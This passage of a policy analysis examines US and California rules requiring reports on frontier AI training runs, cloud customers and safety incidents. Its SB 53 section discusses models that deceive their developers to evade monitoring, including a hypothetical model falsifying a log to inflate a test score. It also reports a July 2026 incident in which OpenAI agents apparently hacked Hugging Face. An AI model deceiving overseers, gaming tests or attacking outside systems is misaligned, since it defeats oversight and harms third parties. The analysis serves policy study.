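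The duty falls on any "covered U.S. person," meaning US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. There is no minimum revenue or number of employees, so new laboratories are not exempt. Read literally, the definition could include an American engineer who helps conduct a run at a foreign laboratory, even if BIS did not want reports from individual employees. But a subsidiary incorporated abroad is a separate entity under foreign law, not a foreign branch, so a US company could have trained a model through one and argued that the subsidiary owed no report. A foreign corporation with a data center in Texas could have made a similar argument, although its staff in Texas would have been covered as individuals.

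### The dispute over burden and frequency

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report and that complying would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber each divided that total by 15 and said the result, about 333 hours per company, was too low. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

The Chamber gave the most concrete reasons. A company would have to involve its lawyers and the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. At 333 hours a year, those five groups would share about 83 hours per quarter, or less than 17 hours each. That may well be too few, but none of the three associations offered its own estimate, and even ten times as many hours would be about 3,300 a year, less than the work of two full-time employees. The Center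 for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supports the rule, calls the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters. That seems right for companies of this size. SIIA's concern for start-ups is weaker still, because any start-up that can afford 10^26 operations would have no trouble paying someone to fill in the form.

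The associations argued for fewer reports, citing the burden of reporting. The Chamber wanted them once a year. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted either annual or semi-annual reports, and CCIA wanted companies to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions.

Annual reports would have badly weakened the rule, because each notice covers only the next six months. If Larkspur filed every April 15, a run that it planned in the summer, started in November and finished in February would first appear in the following April's notice, two months after it ended. Semi-annual notices would cover each period only once, so BIS would have no second forecast to show a change of plan. Quarterly notices cover each period twice, once well in advance and again closer to the time, so BIS could also have seen how often companies' forecasts were wrong. MIRI supported the quarterly schedule and considered anything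 less frequent than every six months insufficient. A better way to reduce the burden would have been to keep the short quarterly notice and ask the long questions less often.

People on both sides of this argument disliked BIS's plan to receive notices at an ordinary email address, even though the answers might describe how a company guards its model weights. SIIA warned that if a company emailed an encrypted attachment and then its password, anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like one used by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. METR wanted end-to-end encryption, and the Center for AI Policy wanted an encrypted file-sharing platform. BIS had promised confidential treatment under the Defense Production Act, but the trade associations also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government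 records. MIRI agreed that the information was extremely sensitive but argued that this should not excuse weak reporting. It proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover training methods that a rival could copy, and the middle level would let other agencies see test results.

### Objections to the threshold, and requests for a second source

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the technology-policy think tank ITIF, agreed that industry data would help the government understand US capabilities and vulnerabilities, but it objected to using training compute as the trigger for reporting. It argued that some models trained with a great deal of computing pose little risk, while more efficient models that perform better could be far more dangerous. It wanted BIS to use performance thresholds instead, in line with draft guidance from the government's AI Safety Institute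 that assesses risk by capabilities.

This criticism of compute is largely correct, and supporters of the rule accepted much of it. MIRI thought compute was the best measure available, but listed ways to improve a model that a count of pretraining operations misses, such as fine-tuning, connecting the model to outside tools and letting it compute for longer before answering. A performance threshold can't trigger a notice of planned training. BIS could have used compute to trigger the early notice and performance to cover strong models that stayed below the compute threshold. The performance threshold would have depended on developers to test their own models and report the results.

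The Center for Data Innovation also argued that questions about who owns and possesses model weights fit open-source projects badly, since volunteers in several countries may build such a model together, with no clear owner. This makes the questions hard to answer, but it is less of a problem for the notice, which depends on who conducts the training run. In practice, some identifiable organization has to pay for 10^26 operations. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, it can tell BIS so.

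Other commenters worried about relying on companies' own reports. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which workers at covered companies could contact BIS, including when they thought their employer's report was misleading. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from an AI policy think tank, recommends a voluntary reporting pathway for company staff and third parties. Chaudhry also wanted chip makers to report large purchases and data centers to report the types and numbers of chips they held, so that BIS could check developers' answers against both. These were probably the most important suggestions in the comments for finding unreported training, because the rule's deadlines for corrections and clarifications only help BIS get complete answers from companies that have already reported.

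### Why the rule never took effect

BIS does not appear to have answered the comments. Agencies normally do so when they publish a final rule, and BIS never published one. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalized, based on a copy from mid-November 2024. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet from late October, developers had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. Because the proposed rule was not binding, this information presumably came from the January survey. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of companies that had reported or indicate whether Commerce had learned of any run it didn't already know about.

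President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order about three months after the comment period closed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had cited three authorities for the rule: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 order that delegates powers under the Act, and the 2023 order. The revocation left the first two in place, so BIS could in principle propose a similar rule again. It would still face the argument that the Act doesn't authorize safety regulation. Critics could support that argument by citing BIS's own announcement, in which the agency called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability."

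The proposed rule is best described as dormant. BIS issued no final version, and the federal regulations in force in July 2026 did not include it, but BIS does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. The Trump administration has shown little interest in reviving it. According to *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the administration's AI Action Plan confirms an intention to avoid burdensome federal AI rules. In October 2024, the Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly by statute, which would have survived the change of president.

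### The four test situations

The unreported large run would clearly have broken the rule, whether or not BIS had heard of the firm. If the firm had filed in recent quarters, it would also have had to send BIS false affirmations, but a firm that had never filed could have stayed silent and looked like any company with nothing to report. The series of small improvements would probably have escaped the rule because no single run passed 10^26 operations, and in this case the rule was weaker than the order. The developer of the rented or scattered run would have had to report the run itself. The four sites might have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough, but each cloud company owned only a quarter of it and the developer arguably possessed none of it, so BIS could not have relied on getting a separate report about the cluster. BIS had the most freedom with the AI-led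 research program, since the firm was already filing and BIS could have asked how much of its research was being done by AI systems, though the rule didn't require BIS to ask. A firm that kept every run below the threshold and acquired no reportable cluster would never have received any questions under the rule, however much of its research had been taken over by AI systems.

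## Reports by cloud companies and chip recipients about their customers' computing

Under the 2023 order and the quarterly rule, the government mostly learned about a training run from whoever was conducting it. It can also ask the companies that supply the computing. A cloud company records who rents its machines and for how long, so its report could expose a customer that had not filed one.

The federal government has tried this twice. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but the proposal doesn't appear to have taken effect. Since November 2026, an export-control rule has required chip suppliers to find out who is using the data centers they sell to abroad. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China and other restricted countries, and it produces information about training only incidentally.

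### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

The first attempt began with section 4.2(c) of President Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processors, storage and networks) to report when a foreign person did business with them to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report their own foreign customers' runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce.

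Until Commerce set its own criteria, a run was reportable only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's definition. A foreign customer could therefore avoid a report by training for longer on a slower cluster.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024, without setting the technical thresholds. The Secretary of Commerce would set them later in binding interpretive rules and update them as technology advanced, according to *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. Violators could face civil or criminal penalties.

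The proposed reporting trigger was broad. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* quotes it as any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result in the training" of a large AI model. A change to an existing arrangement could also be reportable. "By or for" would have covered an American front company acting for a foreign one, and "could result" would have let a provider report based on what a customer had rented, before any training began.

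But a provider had to report only what it knew. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from willful blindness. It's unclear how this standard would have worked with "could result." Read literally, a provider that rented 100,000 advanced chips to a foreign customer for a month would know that the customer could train a reportable model, whatever the customer said it was doing. A narrower reading would require some sign that the customer meant to train one. Commerce seems to have seen the difficulty, because it asked the public which red flags should create a presumption of such training, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. A good list of red flags would have made the rule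 much stronger, since providers could have applied it without inspecting customers' work.

The proposal also required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, under an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Cloud companies had told Commerce that they did not collect a uniform set of data at sign-up, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some commenters thought malicious customers were savvy enough to get around identity checks. That objection is stronger for a hacker who needs a few machines for a week than for an organization renting tens of thousands of chips, which must pay very large bills over several months.

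### Why the proposal left out US customers

The proposal covered only foreign customers because of its legal basis. Section 4.2(c) relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, first declared in 2015, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act gives the President power over dealings in which foreign countries or their nationals have an interest. It does not cover an American laboratory renting machines from an American cloud company unless there is a foreign interest in the deal. For American developers, Biden relied instead on the Defense Production Act and asked the developers themselves to report.

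Reports from developers and reports from cloud providers would rarely have covered the same training run. If an American company trained on rented machines, only that company would have had to report. If a foreign company did, the provider would have had to report, and under the quarterly rule proposed in September 2024 the foreign company usually would not. Commerce would have learned about foreign developers it couldn't easily reach, but it could seldom have checked one report against another. Cloud providers' filings would therefore have been unlikely to expose an American organization that failed to report.

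BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. When Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require training reports. The identity checks were based on his own 2021 order, so Commerce could have gone ahead with those alone. Providers would then have had better customer records but no duty to tell the government about training.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

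The second attempt came out of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as data centers there began serving Chinese customers. BIS responded with an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency is still taking comments. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

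Under the rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are China, Macau, Russia, Iran and about twenty others, most of them under a US arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

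Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's speed. A supplier calculates it by multiplying the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result, so a seller can't lower the rating by quoting a different format. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* estimates that exceeding an aggregate TPP of 12 million takes 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 223 B300s.

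This is a small amount of computing by the standards of the other duties. At 40% of top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, but only a little over two months to train a model like Qwen3-8B, the small open model that took 1.7 × 10^24 operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit "notably low" and says that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that BIS has now rescinded, allowed more than twice as much without a license. Because TPP measures speed rather than total computing, a TPP figure can't show how large a training run is unless someone also knows how long the chips worked on it.

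### What suppliers have to ask

BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain information about how a data center buying its chips checks its own customers, including whether companies or people from restricted countries own or control any of those customers. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the data center a strong incentive to disclose information about its customers.

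The duties continue after delivery. If a data center starts providing computing above the limit to a restricted-country company, whoever owns or operates the chips must get a license, even if it had no part in the original sale. Data centers already providing such computing had 90 days to get one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The limit applies across linked data centers that share work as a single system, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting a cluster.

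Holland & Knight explains that the rule also covers one situation involving training, in which a data center's customer comes from a permitted country but trains models for a restricted-country company, helps train them or supplies models to it. A careful supplier therefore has to ask what the customer is training and for whom. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to get written statements from customers about their uses, including model training, and to put audit rights in their contracts. Data centers that follow this advice could end up with better records of training than any federal agency has.

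A supplier must be able to show BIS the results of its checks but doesn't routinely submit them. BIS learns more when a company applies for a license. It also receives a filing when a supplier uses the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content.

### The monthly reports from five countries

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Katten's summary of key points assigns these reports to the recipients, but its fuller explanation and Greenberg Traurig's both assign them to the exporter.

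Each report lists the parties to the sale, their parent companies, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. It is due on the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

These reports could help officials find large American clusters abroad. Suppose an exporter reports 20,000 B200s for an American company's new site in Malaysia. At about 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 720 million TPP. Dividing by 16 gives a top speed of about 4.5 × 10^19 operations per second, so the site could complete a 10^26 run in about nine weeks at 40% of that speed. An official would know who had acquired this capacity and when, which is close to what cluster owners were to report under the 2023 order. But the official wouldn't know whether the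 company was training anything. And if the company had built the same site in Texas, the exporter would have had nothing to report.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that the November rule's main control does not cover computing rented from data centers inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers of American cloud companies, including customers using data centers in the United States. The November rule therefore doesn't replace the proposal, and neither one currently requires a report when a Chinese company rents machines in Virginia.

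Even its foreign coverage may not last, because a court challenge seems quite possible. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale notes that the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access to computing power. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but BIS now claims much of that authority under existing law.

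### What a computing supplier can observe

Both regimes depend on what suppliers know. The 2023 order listed the records that foreign resellers would have to keep, and that list gives a fair idea of what a cloud company can collect. Billing records also show how many chips a customer used and for how many hours.

| What a supplier can record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, email and telephone number | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
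| Means and source of payment | Who ultimately provides the money |
| Number and type of chips, location and hours | Whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, and what the customer rents elsewhere |
| Internet addresses and times of access | Whether a person or an AI system decided to start the work |

A customer's chip-hours are useful mainly for ruling out a reportable training run. Even at full speed, an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic needs about 28 million chip-hours to complete 10^26 operations. A customer that has used fewer can't have reached the threshold on that supplier's machines with that arithmetic. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. A customer billed for that many hours might have trained a reportable model, or might have used the chips to answer millions of users' questions.

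A supplier often can't tell what a customer is computing by looking at the software. The 2024 proposal, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a cloud product as one on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined." The customer chooses the program and supplies the data, often under privacy protections that the supplier has promised to respect. Researchers have proposed technical ways to verify what chips are doing, but the order's minimum report did not require them. A chip seller knows even less than a cloud company, since it may have no contact with the machines after delivery.

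Supplier reports would help most with detecting the rented or scattered run, but only for some customers. That organization divides 1.2 × 10^26 operations among four cloud companies, so each sees about 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. If the organization is American and rents machines in the United States, neither regime requires any of the four to report it. If it is foreign, the order's interim trigger would not have covered the run because each site was too slow, while the proposal's "could result" wording might have covered it if one provider had known about the other three. The November rule works better for a Chinese company renting at four sites abroad. Finishing a quarter of the run within a year takes about 2,400 H100s, roughly three times the limit, so a supplier that knows who the customer is needs a license for any one of the sites. The unreported large run uses the firm's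 own data center, so no cloud company is involved, and the November rule doesn't apply if the site is in the United States. In the series of small improvements, a cloud company would see a dozen jobs of 3 × 10^24 operations but couldn't tell that they all trained the same model, and the firm could change suppliers between rounds. The AI-led research program would look like any other heavy computing, because the name on the account and the bill would be the same whether people or AI systems were choosing the experiments.

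## California's frontier transparency law

The federal government does not currently require an American company to report on a model it trains in its own data center in the United States. California regulates such companies through Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. A year earlier, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 omits two requirements that the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported were in SB 1047: yearly outside audits of leading AI companies and a way to switch their models off.

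The enacted text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Extra duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law creates four main kinds of document.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who can read it |
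|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | On or before deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public, apart from redactions |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Staff of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) who need to know |
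| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, and officials to whom it or the Attorney General forwards the report |

None of the four is a notice that a training run is planned, under way or finished.

### Deployment and internal use

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run in which it intends to use enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. From that day it must follow the law's whistleblower rules, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't have to tell anyone that it has become a frontier developer, so Cal OES doesn't receive a list of the companies the law covers.

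The transparency report is the only document that the law ties to a particular model. The developer must publish it when deploying the model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff hasn't deployed it and doesn't have to publish a transparency report, regardless of how capable the model is or how much the staff use it.

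The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. This exception sensibly lets a company bring in outside testers early, but it is unclear whether it covers early-access programs in which a business partner both tests a model and gets useful work from it. It is also unclear whether a parent company or subsidiary counts as a third party. The law defines affiliates but uses the term only in the revenue test, so a laboratory could argue that giving thousands of engineers elsewhere in its corporate group access to a model was internal use.

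In a transparency report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their frameworks. The report need not include the amount of training compute, the dates of the run or the cluster used.

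The fictional company Larkspur illustrates the delay. It planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on August 1. Under the 2024 federal proposal, it would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security on April 15, three and a half months earlier. Suppose instead that only SB 53 applies, that Larkspur had $2 billion in revenue last year, and that it keeps the finished model for its own engineers. It files nothing when the run starts or when it ends on November 20. In early January, it assesses the risks of internal use, as its published framework requires, and its engineers start working with the model. If Larkspur sends its summaries to Cal OES at the end of each quarter, the first one to cover this assessment is due on March 31, eight months after training began. By then, the engineers may have spent almost three months using the model to build its successor.

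### The framework and the quarterly summaries

Larkspur's January assessment comes from its frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, three of which concern models that outsiders may never have seen. The developer must describe how it secures unreleased model weights, how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally," and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The last topic includes the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls. The law doesn't define "extensively," so each company can decide how much internal use calls for a review.

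SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that includes its approach to assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and then to follow it. If the developer skips an assessment it promised, it breaks the law. Without this requirement, a developer could avoid reporting by doing no assessments, because the duty to send Cal OES a summary covers only "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use." President Biden's 2023 order had a similar weakness, since a company that had run no red-team tests had no results to report. Under SB 53, a developer can still make a modest promise, such as one assessment a year of only its most capable model. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

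A developer can replace the three-month reporting schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by informing Cal OES in writing, and the law doesn't require Cal OES to approve it. Officials who objected to annual reports would have to argue that a year is unreasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, and they would have a good case.

A bigger problem is that the law doesn't specify what the summaries must contain, so a summary need not name the model, state how much computing went into it or describe what employees are doing with it. The summaries also need to cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,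 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company could conclude in good faith that a model which had doubled the speed of its research posed no such risk.

The law requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not their quarterly summaries. One provision lets Cal OES and the Attorney General forward incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention the summaries. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, an analysis from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that the summaries could become a formality, with companies filing them even when nothing has changed. Such filings are still useful because a company that falsely reports no change risks a penalty,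 but the more serious risk is that nobody with technical knowledge reads them.

Late amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the earlier version, outside researchers could have compared companies' assessments and asked why a company had disclosed nothing about internal use.

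### When a deceptive model is a reportable incident

The law defines four types of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, deception by a model, must meet several conditions but doesn't require harm, so it's the type most likely to bring an internal model to Cal OES's attention.

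- *The model is a frontier model.* The law defines this as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model halfway through its first run, at 6 × 10^25 operations, doesn't yet qualify. The law encourages reports about models below the threshold but doesn't require them.
- *It uses deceptive techniques against its developer.* A model that openly ignores an instruction hasn't deceived anyone, and one that deceives only a customer or another company has deceived the wrong party.
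- *It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.* If a model falsifies a log to get a better test score, its developer might say that it was trying to raise the score and that the damage to monitoring was a side effect. The law gives no method for settling what a model was trying to do.
- *The deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.* Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation, but the text is less restrictive. It excludes only tests designed to provoke this behavior, so deception during a test of hacking skills, or during ordinary training, can still count.
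- *The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.* This refers back to the definition with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and the developer makes the first judgment.

The last condition probably excludes the most cases. A company may catch a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system and reasonably decide that the episode doesn't make a disaster on that scale materially more likely. But a state that wants early warning would need reports of such episodes, including repeated ones.

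The 15-day deadline runs from the date the developer discovers the incident, so it does not start if a deception goes undetected. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's reporting form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A report of an incident involving internal use could therefore be the state's first evidence that an unreleased model exists. Members of the public can also report incidents.

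### Adding up the computing

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computing used for a model's original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications." The 2024 federal proposal used the same figure but is most naturally read as applying it to each run separately.

In the example of the series of small improvements, the firm's model becomes a frontier model under California's law in the seventh round, but it never would if each run were counted separately. The firm became a frontier developer in that same round if it decided on each round separately. If it planned all twelve rounds at the outset, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining, because the definition covers computing that a person "intends to use." Only the firm's internal planning documents would show which of these happened.

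The wording also works fairly well for reinforcement learning, because computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the operations used to generate a model's practice attempts.

Two other cases are harder. Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 more. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model, and this company supplied only about a fiftieth of it. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has any duties for the model. The second case is distillation, which SB 53 doesn't mention. The new model has its own weights, so its developer could argue that the computing used to train the original model doesn't count toward the new model's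 total.

The law also covers only foundation models, those trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks. The federal proposal's threshold applied to any AI model. A company could build a large model solely to write and test machine-learning code and claim that it was too specialized to count. That claim would be hard to defend if the model had started out as a general language model, as most coding models do.

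Even in the clear cases, crossing the threshold only changes the company's legal status. It doesn't have to file anything on that day.

### The revenue test and the penalties

The revenue test determines which developers must produce a framework and summaries of internal use. It is based on gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share an owner with it. A small laboratory inside a large technology group therefore counts as large, while an independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few sales does not, as long as no investor controls it. Such a laboratory might well use its best model only internally while developing a better one, and California would not require a framework or summaries from it.

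Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the law's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it. SB 53 preserves the duties and remedies in other laws, so the Attorney General could try to punish the company under one of those laws.

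Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies to a developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A company just above the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for one violation, and the richest developers would barely notice the cost. Bad publicity and the lawsuit itself are probably better deterrents than the penalty.

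### Confidentiality and whistleblowers

California's Public Records Act doesn't apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or reports from protected employees. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with a court order could later compare the full version with the published one.

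Employees are therefore the most likely source of information about a model that a company is keeping secret. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly, and share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director the employee accuses.

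Employees can enforce these protections in court. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. Others can't sue a developer for breaking SB 53 itself, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

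SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs may know far more about an undisclosed run but not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors. SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations of law to certain authorities. But training a frontier model without telling the state doesn't violate SB 53, so an engineer who knew only that a secret run was under way would have no violation to report. The engineer would need evidence of something more, such as a missing summary, a false public statement or a serious danger. If developers had to notify the state of training runs, failing to do so would be a violation that many more employees could safely report.

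### The reviews due by January 1, 2027

The law requires the first of three yearly reviews around the end of its first year in force. Cal OES must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on the disclosures from covered employees. Both reports will include only anonymous, aggregated information, and neither has to cover the internal-use summaries.

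The third provision, a review of the law's definitions, is more important for finding hidden training. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether people can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and their "external verifiability," so that someone other than the developer can check them.

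Training compute does well on the first of these considerations because a developer can calculate it in advance. But it is hard to verify externally, because outsiders' estimates can be very rough and SB 53 doesn't require any developer to publish the figure. The Department could recommend that transparency reports include training compute, which would take developers very little extra work. This would help outsiders check released models, but not internal ones. For internal models, the Department would need to consider a measure that leaves evidence outside the company, such as the size of the computing cluster.

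The Department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model directly, according to that version's official summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

### The law's record so far

SB 53's main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. Cal OES accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries through a confidential online portal, described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The agency does not appear to have published the number it has received. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, 2026, privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. At the same hearing, a Cal OES official said that a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging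 Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The first prominent accusation that a company had violated the law came within weeks of it taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for such models, against behavior like deception and sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

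OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests showed that the model lacked this ability, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

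OpenAI's explanation may be right, but it depends on an unclear sentence that OpenAI wrote and on tests that OpenAI calls proxies. A good-faith defense would be of limited use to the company, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and published a safety report, which outsiders could compare with the framework. If OpenAI had kept the model for its own engineers, there would have been no transparency report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already pointed out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have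 required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030 to assess compliance with each company's safety protocol and send a summary to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill.

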